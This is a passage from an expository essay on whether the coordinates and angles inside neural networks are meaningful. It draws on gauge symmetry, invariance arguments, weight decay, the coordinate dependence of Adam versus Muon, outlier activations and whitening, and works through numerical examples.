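A related dispute is whether gauge symmetries have observable consequences like those of Galileo's ship. Nothing inside the cabin of a smoothly moving ship reveals its speed, but its speed relative to the shore is observable. Many philosophers thought that gauge symmetries had no such observable counterpart. Greaves and Wallace (2011), in *Empirical consequences of symmetries*, argue that they do, and give an example from electromagnetism. Gomes (2019), in *Holism as the empirical significance of symmetries*, agrees only for a finite subset of gauge transformations, and argues that their significance lies in relations between subsystems.

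Rovelli builds a general account on such relations. In his example, three spaceships in otherwise empty space can measure only the distances between them. Their absolute positions are gauge-dependent, and two gaps describe the fleet completely. A second fleet of two ships, with one gap, then arrives. The five ships together have four gaps, but the two separate descriptions contain only three. They lack the distance between a ship in one fleet and a ship in the other, and calculating it requires a position from each. Rovelli therefore calls gauge-dependent variables "handles" through which systems couple. Likewise, in electromagnetism, the equation for the interaction with an electron contains the potential and not just the field.

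The same thing happens when we cut the toy network in two, even if we allow only rotations and reflections. The invariants of the hidden vectors alone are their lengths, both 1, and the right angle between them. The only invariant of the readout (2,3) alone is its length, 3.61. These invariants don't determine the outputs, because a readout of (3.61,0) has the same length but gives 3.61 and 0 instead of 2 and 3. They leave out the readout's direction relative to the hidden vectors, which the coordinates of the two halves together specify.

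Rovelli's account gives a reason to measure hidden vectors against the readout weights, but no reason to think that a hidden vector's coordinates mean anything on their own. He grants that restricting physics to invariants isn't wrong, since (quantum theory aside) we can always enlarge the system to include whatever it couples to. For the whole toy network, the dot products of the readout with the hidden vectors are invariant, and they are the network's outputs.

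### Where the analogy breaks down

Physicists and machine-learning researchers differ on how literally to take the comparison with gauge symmetry. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, calls the freedom to rescale ReLU neurons "directly analogous" to it. François and Ravera (2026), whose background is in gauge theory, are more careful in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*. They say they are not claiming a gauge symmetry in the field-theoretic sense, and they take from physics only the practice of replacing coordinate-dependent quantities with invariant ones, such as the product of a head's query and key matrices.

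The caution seems right to me mainly because a network's weights are numbers in a file, and anyone with the file can read them.

No instrument can measure the absolute value of a potential. Some philosophers have proposed that one potential in each set of gauge-equivalent potentials is the real one, a view known as "one true gauge". Berghofer and François report the standard objection that no experiment could determine which one it is. This objection does not apply to a pragmatist who takes a network's trained weights as its true gauge, because the pragmatist can read them from the file.

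The comparison works better for someone who can only send a model text and see its replies, and so cannot tell θ from θ′. Whether a transformation counts as a mere change of description thus depends on which features matter and who can observe them. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) discusses a proposal along these lines by the philosopher Adam Caulton, who treats the claim that a given transformation preserves every physically important feature as a hypothesis rather than a mathematical result.

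Dirac's argument fails for networks as well. Given the starting weights, the order of the training data and the update rule, gradient descent determines every weight at every step, including those that a rewriting could change. These weights also affect how training goes. Terin trained a network of 20 ReLU neurons on a noisy curve, with and without a penalty that pulls each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights towards equal length. A neuron with lengths 4 and 1 computes the same function when rescaled to 2 and 2, so the penalty only favours one of many equivalent settings. At a learning rate of 0.02, ordinary training became unstable, while training with the penalty stayed stable, though with a larger error than ordinary training reached at lower rates. Terin notes that the penalty changes how training proceeds, whereas choosing a gauge in physics changes no prediction.

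If we multiply all the distances in a system of gravitating bodies by c and all the masses by c³, Newton's equations still hold. Giulini does not count this as a symmetry, because it relates two systems with different masses, whereas a symmetry changes the motion and leaves the masses fixed. Similarly, rotating a network's hidden vectors preserves its function only if we also rotate the weights. This relates two different networks if the weights are part of what we are describing, as the masses are, but two descriptions of one thing if the weights are only a means of writing down a function. The algebra is the same either way, so the analogy with physics can't justify the premise that a model is nothing more than its function.

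### What a claim has to name

Yao and colleagues give the most developed version of the purist view, and it does not depend on physics. They ask researchers making a claim about hidden vectors to name four things: the object the claim is about, the procedure that produces it, the predicate (what the claim asserts of the object), and the group of transformations that count as mere changes of description.

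One example is the claim that two steering vectors in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model have a cosine above 0.9. The object is a pair of displacements, the procedure computes each one by subtracting one average hidden vector from another, and the predicate is "has a cosine above 0.9". The group consists of rotations and reflections, along with one positive scale. The procedure is equivariant under this group and the predicate is invariant, so if the claim is true of one network, it is true of every rewritten version. For vectors in the key space of a head with RoPE, the group must include a separate scale for each coordinate pair. Those scales can change the cosine, so the same claim fails the invariance requirement there.

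Researchers may not rescue the claim by shrinking the group. Yao and colleagues require the group to contain every rewriting that the architecture allows at the reading point, a minimum they call the architectural floor. They justify this requirement with their architectural invariance proposition, which covers any rewriting that preserves the network's function for every setting of the weights and changes the hidden vectors at the reading point by one fixed transformation. If a claim is true before such a rewriting and false after it, the claim is not a property of the model function. This is the four-line argument from the start of the section, limited to rewritings that belong to a group. With this limit, the dimension of the span stays admissible, because no single invertible transformation turns vectors that span a plane into vectors on a line.

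Yao and colleagues apply the test to KeyDiff (2025), a method that saves memory by deleting some of the keys a model has stored for earlier tokens. KeyDiff chooses which keys to delete by their cosines with other keys in the same head. Suppose a head without RoPE has the keys (3,1) and (3,−1), whose cosine is 0.8. Doubling the first entry of every query and halving that of every key leaves all the attention scores unchanged, but the keys become (1.5,1) and (1.5,−1), whose cosine is 0.38. KeyDiff could therefore delete different keys in two networks that compute the same function.

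As a replacement, Yao and colleagues propose a distance that weights the difference between two keys by the queries the model actually produces:

d² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ.

The quantity d² is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. In the example, the swap changes the score by 0 for the query (1,0) and by 4 for the query (0,2), so d² is (0 + 16)/2 = 8. After the rewriting, the queries are (2,0) and (0,2), but the changes are still 0 and 4, so d² is still 8.

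Yao and colleagues object to explaining KeyDiff's performance by cosines, though they don't question how well it performs. The purist has a good point here. If someone says that the model treats two tokens alike because their keys have a cosine of 0.8, the rewritten network is a counterexample, since it treats the tokens in exactly the same way with a cosine of 0.38. A cosine can be at most part of the explanation, which also has to include the distribution of the queries. When the queries are spread evenly in all directions and the keys have equal lengths, the cosine ranks pairs of keys just as d does. KeyDiff may work because training leaves queries and keys close enough to that condition, which would be a fact about the trained coordinates.

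Naming a group is a weak test if researchers can choose any group. Yao and colleagues point out that a researcher can always make a claim pass by choosing a smaller group or asserting less, so they measure a claim's strength by the largest group under which it remains true. "These vectors lie in a plane" remains true under every invertible linear map. "These vectors are at right angles" holds under rotations, reflections and a common change of scale, and "these vectors have length 5" holds only under rotations and reflections. If an analysis has several steps, the most restrictive one usually determines the group for the whole analysis. For example, if a researcher estimates a direction by subtracting averages, compares it by cosine and then scales it to a fixed length, the result can support only a claim that holds under rotations and reflections. In the residual stream, such a claim falls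 below the architectural floor, because the architecture also allows a change of scale.

"Strength" here means breadth, though, and a broader claim often contains less information. We learn less about a set of vectors from knowing that they lie in a plane than from knowing the angles between them. The claims that hold under every rewriting of the network are claims about its outputs.

### The objection from one particular set of weights

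Training returns a single set of weights, so a pragmatist can say that the geometry of those weights is a fact about the object researchers actually have, even if other weights could compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this. They say their framework only specifies what the fact is about, which is the weights together with the training procedure that produced them. Researchers must show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs before they attribute it to anything more general than that one run, and Yao and colleagues say researchers rarely do this.

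This concedes the pragmatist's main point for any question about one model. Someone auditing a deployed model wants to know about its weights, so what another seed would have produced is irrelevant. Yao and colleagues do not object to the auditor using a cosine in the trained coordinates, provided the auditor presents it as a measurement of the weights.

General claims need evidence from more than one training run, whether or not the quantity measured is invariant under reparameterization. Another seed produces a somewhat different function, so the dimension of a span could differ between runs just as a cosine could. Invariance shows that a claim also holds for rewritten versions of the same network, which nobody trained. Agreement between runs is evidence that it holds for the weights training is likely to produce. A statistic that changes under rewriting could still be the same in every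 run if training always favoured similar coordinates, and it would then be more useful for predicting the next model than an invariant that varied from seed to seed.

With this concession, the objection to explanations like the one for KeyDiff still holds, because a cosine can be a fact about the weights without being the reason for what the model does.

### Defining interpretability by symmetry

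A related proposal makes symmetry part of the definition of interpretability. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing definitions give no way to test whether a model is interpretable, and offers four conditions. The basic condition, inference equivariance, concerns a user who translates the model's input into familiar terms and predicts the output from those. The prediction should match what the user gets by running the model and translating its output. Checking this for every input is impossible in practice, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. The other conditions make the check manageable and the translation sound. The model should discard information irrelevant to the task, its concepts should mean what the user's concepts mean, and it should belong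 to a class of models the user can reason about.

These transformations are translations between a model and a person, so the proposal is not a version of the purist argument. Rewriting the weights leaves the outputs unchanged, so it can't affect whether a user predicts them correctly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, nevertheless summarize the proposal as requiring explanations to stay the same across internal descriptions that produce the same behaviour. That requirement is closer to what Yao and colleagues ask for.

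Joshi and colleagues object that the proposal does not say how violating a symmetry makes an actual interpretability method fail. They also object that it risks a streetlight effect, in which researchers look only where looking is easy. A model may contain structure that affects its behaviour but matches no human concept, and a definition built on human concepts would lead researchers to overlook it.

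*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the first objection by turning each symmetry into a constraint, with a numerical score for how far a model violates it. Developers can train a model to reduce the score or design an architecture that satisfies the constraint for every input. The language models Barbiero and colleagues built this way matched the performance of equivalent opaque ones. But researchers still can't tell from the score which probe or steering vector will stop working because of a violation.

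The purist argument has the same gap, since key cosines are not invariant and KeyDiff works anyway. Joshi and colleagues would instead start by asking which explanations fit the evidence equally well. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's data, no method can separate them using that data alone. A vector the researcher labels "sentiment" may then also shift the topic, and the researcher can know of this risk before using the vector.

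## The case that architecture and training choose the coordinates

Countless other settings of the weights compute the same function as a trained network, but training is far more likely to produce some of them than others. The pragmatist argument starts from this difference. The loss is the same for every equivalent setting because it depends only on the outputs on the training data, but other parts of training depend on the weights themselves. The random initialization gives the weights a particular scale, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) takes different steps from different settings, and weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. If these influences confine trained networks to the same small part of each equivalence class in every run, then a cosine measured in one network is evidence about networks from other runs, even though a reparameterization could change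 it.

The activation function already fixes the neurons' axes, so the pragmatist needs this argument mainly for the residual stream and attention heads.

### Gradient descent under rotations and stretches

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues first stated this argument in full in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They wanted a score for how similar two networks' hidden vectors are, and had to decide which transformations the score should ignore. They grant that the next layer can absorb any invertible matrix applied to these vectors, so that the network seems to work as before, but they object that training would have gone differently.

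The toy network shows why. Its hidden vectors are (1,0) and (0,1) and its readout is (2,3), so its outputs are 2 and 3. Suppose the target for the first input is 3, and gradient descent on half the squared error updates only the readout. Each step adds the learning rate times the error times the hidden vector to the readout. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step moves the readout to (2.5,3), and the outputs become 2.5 and 3.

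After the rewriting by D, the hidden vectors are (1,0) and (1,1) and the readout is (2,1). The same step moves the readout to (2.5,1) and the outputs to 2.5 and 3.5, so training on the first input now also changes the second output. After a 45-degree rotation instead of D, the step gives outputs of 2.5 and 3, as in the original network.

In general, training the readout on one input for a step changes the output on another input in proportion to the dot product of their hidden vectors. Rotations preserve these dot products, but D doesn't. The cosine therefore affects which function the network will compute after more training, although the purist is right that it is not a property of the function the network computes now.

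The scale of each direction matters too. In a linear model, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the inputs have variance 4 along one direction and 1 along another, and the learning rate is 0.2, each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.2 along the first direction and by 0.8 along the second. After five steps, 0.03% of the error remains along the first and 33% along the second. If training stops early, the network has learned less along the low-variance direction, and stretching the inputs in that direction beforehand would have changed the result. A rotation doesn't change the variances. Kornblith and colleagues note that if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussians, rotating the activations gives the same distribution of training runs.

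Kornblith and colleagues also found evidence that the relative scale of different directions recurs across training runs. They trained two image classifiers with the same architecture from different initializations, then plotted the test images along the first two principal components of an intermediate layer (the directions in which its hidden vectors vary most). The two plots looked alike. Distances between images depend mainly on these large components, so they were also similar in both networks. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a comparison should ignore rotations, reflections and a common change of scale, but should take into account the relative scale of different directions. They also give a practical reason: a score that is unchanged by every invertible matrix fails once a layer has at least as many neurons as the dataset has examples.

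Kornblith and colleagues would ignore the same transformations that RMSNorm permits in the residual stream, so they and a purist ask for the same invariance there, though for different reasons. They disagree about queries, keys and values, where the architecture allows stretches. Neither position supports a pragmatist who wants to interpret single coordinates of the residual stream, because a rotation can change every coordinate.

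### What weight decay does to a product

When training penalizes large weights, stretches can also increase the penalty. Suppose two matrices A and B affect the outputs only through their product, AB = M, as the transposed query matrix and the key matrix do in an attention head without RoPE. If k is the inner dimension, replacing A with AG and B with G⁻¹B leaves the unpenalized loss unchanged for any G in GL(k), the group of invertible k × k matrices.

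In the smallest case, A and B are single numbers with ab = 6. The pairs (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−2, −3) all give the right product, but their squares sum to 37, 13 and 13. Substituting b = 6/a makes the sum a² + 36/a². Its derivative, 2a − 72/a³, is zero when a⁴ = 36, so the minimum sum is 12, reached when a and b are both √6 (about 2.45) or both −√6. The penalty therefore narrows the choice of a from any nonzero number to two values that differ only in sign. This remaining freedom corresponds to O(1), the group consisting of 1 and −1.

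The same thing happens with matrices. Let A and B have the smallest sum of squared entries among all pairs with product M, and change them slightly with G = I + tS, where S is symmetric and t is small. Since G⁻¹ is about I − tS, the sum changes by

2t · tr(S(AᵀA − BBᵀ)),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. At a minimum this must be zero for every S, so AᵀA = BBᵀ. A pair that meets this condition is balanced.

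Rotations are then the only freedom left, provided A and B have full rank k. Call the shared matrix P = AᵀA = BBᵀ, and suppose that AG and G⁻¹B are also balanced. Then GᵀPG = G⁻¹PG⁻ᵀ, or HPH = P with H = GGᵀ. Multiplying by P^½ on both sides gives (P^½HP^½)² = P². A positive definite matrix has only one positive definite square root, so P^½HP^½ = P, which makes H the identity and G orthogonal. Singh (2026) proves a matching lemma in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, showing that only orthogonal matrices leave the sum of squares unchanged for every pair A and B.

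Balance would make it much easier to defend interpreting the angles between keys. In a balanced head, MᵀM = BᵀAᵀAB = (BᵀB)², so BᵀB is the square root of MᵀM. The dot products between keys depend on the key matrix B only through BᵀB, so M determines them, and reparameterizing the head doesn't change M. In a head with RoPE, the penalty equalizes the lengths of the query and key weights within each coordinate pair. This removes the free scales and leaves only rotations, which preserve angles. For a SwiGLU neuron, the penalty fixes the scale of the linear factor but not its sign.

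Because of the normalizer, the loss doesn't depend on the overall scale of the residual stream. Weight decay keeps pushing this scale down, since a smaller scale always means a lower penalty. Gradient steps push it up. The gradient has no component along the direction that changes only the scale, so each step is perpendicular to the weight vector and makes it longer. The stream's absolute norm therefore depends partly on the learning rate and the strength of the decay.

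Weight decay balances the two factors gradually. In gradient descent with very small steps, the loss changes AᵀA and BBᵀ by equal amounts, so their difference stays constant without weight decay and shrinks as e^(−2λt) with decay of strength λ. Without decay, a network that starts at (a, b) = (1, 6) always has a² − b² = −35. A network that starts near zero stays nearly balanced throughout training, so a small initialization can produce near-balance without weight decay.

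### How far this holds for AdamW

Most language models have been trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, and the derivation does not carry over exactly to either. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the recent root-mean-square size of that gradient. While a gradient keeps its sign, the weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per step, regardless of the gradient's size. AdamW also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. This shrinkage is separate from the division (see the update equations in Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*), so AdamW is not minimizing the loss plus a sum of squares.

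For ab = 6, the answer is the same anyway. If a and b are both positive, their gradients have the same sign, so Adam moves them by nearly equal amounts. Each step multiplies their difference by 1 − ηλ until they are equal.

The results differ when one number a multiplies two others, with targets ab₁ = 6 and ab₂ = 6. The sum of squares is smallest at a = 2.91 and b₁ = b₂ = 2.06, where a² = b₁² + b₂². But if b₁ and b₂ start out equal, AdamW moves all three numbers by nearly the same amount, and they all end up near 2.45, so a² is about 6 and b₁² + b₂² is about 12. AdamW has removed the freedom to rescale, but by equalizing individual entries rather than the lengths of whole vectors. With noisy gradients, the end point also depends on how the noise is spread over the weights.

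The pull is also slow. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the difference. A run of 100,000 steps leaves 5% of the original difference, while 1,000 steps of fine-tuning leave 97%. Weight decay can therefore explain why a long pretraining run ends near particular scales, but brief fine-tuning will not restore a rewritten model's old coordinates. To check the balance of a head without RoPE, one can compare W_QW_Qᵀ with W_KW_Kᵀ, where W_Q and W_K are the query and key weight matrices.

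### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

Weight decay that penalises the sum of squared weights cannot favour one set of axes over another, because rotation leaves that sum unchanged. If the axes of the residual stream are special in trained models, something else has made them so. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues asked why these large values line up with coordinates when the architecture gives the coordinates almost no special role. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch of 128 sequences.

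Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis to avoid relying on a threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. The entries of a randomly oriented vector in many dimensions behave like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with 1,279 standard Gaussian entries and a single entry of 20 has a kurtosis of about 74. A value well above 3 is therefore a sign that the coordinates are special, though a value of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't. They found values far above 3 in the trained model, and almost exactly 3 after applying a random rotation to the same vectors.

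They then tried to rule out possible causes. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that has one shared gain and no mean subtraction. To test whether rounding errors during training were responsible, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation for every read and write, and the other used a different rotation for each. Both trained as well as the ordinary model, and in both the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

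In the model with a shared rotation, however, the heavy tails reappeared when the vectors were expressed in the coordinates that the blocks use. With independent rotations, only slight tails appeared. So the outliers follow the axes in which the weights are stored, and they grow large only when many layers share those axes. Adam scales the update to each stored weight separately, so Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the outliers to it, though they allowed that another mechanism might be involved.

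Earlier work had not made the obvious comparison with a model trained without Adam. Caples and Neuhaus did so in 2024, using a 12-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, which treats all directions alike. The SGD run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

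Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in a series of GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam, 70 for RMSProp (which, like Adam, divides by each weight's own gradient size) and about 3 for SGD. Their SGD model predicted text less well, so that comparison alone could not separate the effect of the optimizer from that of model quality. They then built OrthoAdam, which runs Adam on gradients expressed in rotated coordinates. It removed the outliers without hurting performance. The OrthoAdam result is stronger evidence than the SGD runs because OrthoAdam changes Adam's axes but keeps its speed.

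Adam seems to benefit from the stored axes in some respects. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates for the whole parameter space. Training slowed by 16% for GPT-2 and by 96% for a small vision transformer. This seems at first to conflict with the rotated models of 2023, which trained normally.

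But a rotation of the whole parameter space mixes weights from different layers, which no rewriting of the network does. A rotation of the residual stream mixes much less. In matrices that read from the stream, it mixes only weights that lead into the same output, and Maes and colleagues found that this did not harm training. In matrices that write to the stream, it mixes weights that leave the same input, which slowed training somewhat. They also found that Adam trained GPT-2 faster when they replaced each layer's stored axes with the singular directions of that layer's gradient, updated every 200 steps.

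### A symmetry test for optimizers

Singh turns the suspicion about Adam into a general test. An optimizer passes if it is equivariant under rotations, meaning that rotating the initial weights rotates the weights at every later step in the same way and changes nothing else.

If a gradient is (3,4), Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, which gives the direction (1,1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5,0), Adam's step becomes (1,0), which rotates back to (0.6,0.8) and is not parallel to (1,1). Gradient descent steps along (5,0), which rotates back to (3,4), so the rotation doesn't change its direction. Swapping the gradient's two entries or flipping a sign only swaps or flips the entries of Adam's step to match, because Adam divides each entry separately by its absolute value.

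Singh proves that no fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry separately can pass. An optimizer that uses only the current gradient matrix G passes exactly when its update has the form H(GGᵀ)G for some matrix-valued function H. H can depend on GGᵀ because a rotation Q turns G into GQ and leaves GGᵀ unchanged. Muon, a newer optimizer, also passes. It keeps the singular directions of the averaged gradient matrix and sets every nonzero singular value to 1, and neither step acts on entries individually.

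Singh compared nine optimizers on matrix sensing to see whether failing the test changes what a model learns. The task is to reconstruct a 40×40 matrix of rank 3 from random weighted sums of its entries. There were fewer sums than entries, so infinitely many matrices fitted them perfectly, and the optimizer determined which one training found. The model was a product UVᵀ, which has the rotation symmetry by construction.

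Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam that divides the whole gradient by one shared number all pass the test. Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor fail it. Over three seeds, the highest relative error in the passing group was 0.313, and the lowest in the failing group was 0.337. Adam's average error was between 0.56 and 0.58 at every learning rate where it fit the data.

The symmetry explains only part of this. Singh gave Adam one shared divisor per row, which restores the symmetry but keeps step sizes unequal, and this closed only about 30% of the gap to the shared-number version. Two other optimizers were exceptions to the pattern. Signum fails the test but recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell over a long schedule, and Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five matrix sizes. Very small steps did not, however, make Adam agree with gradient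 descent. On four hyperspectral images, which record many colour bands per pixel, Adam's solution stayed at least 293 times as far from gradient descent's as the shared-number version's did.

The experiment closest to interpretability used pairs of transformers that Singh calls twins. Both twins computed the same function at the start, but in one, Singh had multiplied each head's query and key matrices by the same random rotation. Singh then trained both on the same data in the same order. To control for rounding error, Singh also trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million. The models had two layers and four heads and learned addition modulo 47.

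With SGD and the shared-number version of Adam, the rotated twins stayed as close as the control pairs. With Muon, the twins drifted apart later in training, but by the same amount as the control pairs. With ordinary Adam, the twins' outputs already differed at the first step by about 10,000 times as much as the control pair's. By the end of training, the difference between the twins' query-key products was 56% of the size of the product.

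That product is invariant under the rotation, so the twins had learned different attention patterns, not the same patterns in different coordinates. Averaging the weights of two such twins, trained on text, also raised the loss by 0.052 nats, even after Singh rotated one to match the other. Averaging twins trained with the optimizers that pass did not raise the loss. Neither did averaging copies fine-tuned from the published GPT-2 weights, so the separation seems to require training from scratch.

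This counts against a purist who treats two equivalent networks as one model for every purpose, because they can become different functions if training with Adam continues. It supports the pragmatist less than it seems to. It shows that Adam's path depends on the coordinates, but not that the path reliably leads to the same solution. Rotating a random Gaussian initialization gives an equally likely one, so the twins are like two seeds that happen to start from the same function. If Adam drew every head towards the same coordinates and the same solution, the twins should have converged, but they ended 56% apart.

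### Outliers under Muon

The symmetry test also predicts that outliers will disappear once nothing in the network or its training depends on the axes of the stream. Suppose the initial weights have no preferred direction, the optimizer passes the test and nothing else in the network depends on the axes. Then every rotation of a trained network is as likely an outcome of training as the network itself, so no axis can be special.

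Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, provide a good check on this claim. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens each. They varied the optimizer, whether the normalizer has one gain per coordinate or one shared gain, and whether a learned matrix stands between the residual stream and the embedding and readout tables. This matrix spreads any outliers from the embeddings over many coordinates, and engineers can fold it into the tables after training.

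| Optimizer | Gains | Extra embedding matrix | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | One per coordinate | No | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | One per coordinate | No | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | One per coordinate | Yes | 703 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | One shared | No | 67 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | One shared | Yes | 0.04 |

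Switching the optimizer for most of the weights barely reduced the outliers. They vanished only when Park and colleagues also dealt with the gains and the embeddings, as the symmetry argument predicts. Elhage and colleagues saw outliers with a single shared gain under Adam, and Park and colleagues saw them with separate gains under Muon. Either source of axis dependence, Adam or separate gains, therefore seems to be enough to produce outliers.

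*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) fits this pattern less well. It compares models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained with six optimizers, by the ratio of the largest activation to the median one. Muon had the lowest ratio, but Shampoo, which also passes Singh's test, had the highest. Something other than the ideal update rule must have depended on the axes in those networks, perhaps the gains or a detail of the implementation.

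Vlassis and colleagues also found that neither this ratio nor kurtosis predicted which optimizer's models would lose the most accuracy when quantized. Models trained with Shampoo generally lost the least. Rotating outliers away makes a given model easier to quantize, but the size of the outliers is a poor guide for comparing models trained differently. A statistic that depends on coordinates can therefore be informative within one training recipe but misleading for comparisons between recipes.

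This matters more as developers move away from Adam. Kimi K2's developers pretrained the trillion-parameter model with a variant of Muon, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as further cases. Developers who use Muon usually train the embeddings with Adam or AdamW. In Park and colleagues' experiments, that combination still produced an excess kurtosis of 1,575, so these models may well have outlier axes too.

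The optimizer also affects the relative scales that Kornblith and colleagues wanted to respect. Ruan and colleagues report that Muon spreads the variance of hidden vectors more evenly over many directions than Adam or SGD does. *ResBM* (2026) attributes part of the concentration of variance in a few directions to AdamW. Large principal components may recur across seeds, but their share of the variance depends on the optimizer.

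The choice of optimizer makes less difference during fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon and Adam on eight fine-tuning tasks and found only small differences in activation kurtosis. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks and with Adam on two, and the other two were practically tied. If outlier axes form during pretraining, researchers need to know which optimizer the developers used at that stage.

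### Whether favoured axes carry meaning

Training with Adam favours some axes in the residual stream. But to interpret single coordinates, a pragmatist also needs those axes to line up with features of the input.

Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates carry little information about the input. In the pretrained models they examined, the same coordinates had outliers whatever the text was, and a value that hardly depends on the input can't carry much information about it. Park and colleagues' outlier-free model averaged 41.4 over ten benchmarks at full precision, against 41.5 for the Adam model, which supports this view. *S2D* (2026) takes a middle position, in which the dominant directions of the weight matrices carry meaning but their extreme magnitudes are mostly a by-product of the optimizer.

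Some evidence points the other way. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) studied the very large activations that appear on the first token of a text. To test whether they arise only because the ordinary stream has to serve too many functions, it gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer. The models rebuilt the outlier inside the new channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made the outlier larger. The paper concludes that these activations have a function.

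An outlier can have a function without representing a concept, however. For example, attention heads often put most of their weight on the first token when their output wouldn't be useful, and an outlier there could help keep a head inactive. But the outlier isn't necessary for this, since Park and colleagues found the same attention pattern in their model without massive activations.

Activations can also favor the coordinate axes by being sparse along them, meaning that a few entries account for most of each vector. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, found that AdamW gives sparser activations in GPT-2 than Muon does. They attribute this to the norm behind each optimizer. Adam's norm implicitly penalizes the sum of the absolute values of a layer's inputs, which encourages zeros. We would expect this sparsity if single axes stood for features that are usually absent,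 but a few outliers would produce the same sparsity score. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features line up with the outlier coordinates, but give no details.

The shared-rotation model of 2023 could settle whether meaning follows the same axes as the heavy tails. Its residual stream has two sets of axes, one in which the vectors are stored and one in which the weights read them, related by a known rotation. When each normalizer has one shared gain, only Adam treats the two sets differently. The heavy tails appear along the axes in which the weights read the vectors. To test whether meaning does too, researchers could measure how selectively each axis responds to labelled concepts in new text and how specifically the outputs change when they alter the vector along it. They would have to compare axes with similar variance, because a large coordinate affects the outputs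 more just because of its size.

If Adam's axes were consistently more selective than the stored axes across training runs, individual coordinates of the residual stream would be worth interpreting in models trained with Adam. Their numbering would still be arbitrary, because Adam treats all orderings of the coordinates alike. If both sets of axes were equally selective, Adam's axes would determine where large values appear but not what the network represents there.

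## The intermediate view: compute the coordinates from the model itself

Purists object to the cosine between two keys because rewriting the network can change it, and pragmatists answer that the coordinates come from training. Researchers who take an intermediate view still measure angles, but in new coordinates that they compute from the model by a fixed rule. Rewriting the network changes the hidden vectors, but the computed coordinates change to match, so the measurement stays the same. Such coordinates are called canonical. For example, Yao and colleagues propose replacing the cosine between keys with a distance that gets its weighting from the model's queries.

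### Whitening

The best-known rule is whitening, which rescales hidden vectors so that they vary by the same amount in every direction. Let S be the average of hhᵀ over a set of inputs. The whitened version of a hidden vector h is S^(−½)h, so the dot product of the whitened versions of u and v is uᵀS⁻¹v. Most researchers subtract the mean hidden vector first, which makes S the covariance matrix. The proof below covers both versions, but only the one without subtraction works for the toy network, because subtracting the mean puts its two hidden vectors on one line through the origin, and S then has no inverse.

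Suppose h becomes Dh for every input. Then hhᵀ becomes DhhᵀDᵀ, so S becomes DSDᵀ, whose inverse is D⁻ᵀS⁻¹D⁻¹. The new whitened product is

(Du)ᵀ D⁻ᵀS⁻¹D⁻¹ (Dv) = uᵀS⁻¹v,

which is the old one.

For the toy network's original hidden vectors, (1,0) and (0,1), S is half the identity and S⁻¹ is twice the identity, so the whitened product is 0. After the rewriting by D, the vectors are (1,0) and (1,1), S is [[1,0.5],[0.5,0.5]], and S⁻¹ is [[2,−2],[−2,4]]. S⁻¹ sends (1,1) to (0,2), whose dot product with (1,0) is 0. The whitened product is therefore unchanged, while the ordinary cosine rises from 0 to 0.71.

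The whitened coordinates are not invariant. They are (1.41,0) and (0,1.41) for the original network but (1.26,−0.63) and (0.63,1.26) for the rewritten one, which are the same two vectors rotated. Whitening therefore reduces the freedom in choosing coordinates from any invertible linear map, GL(d), to rotations and reflections, O(d). This makes claims about lengths and angles invariant, but not claims about single coordinates.

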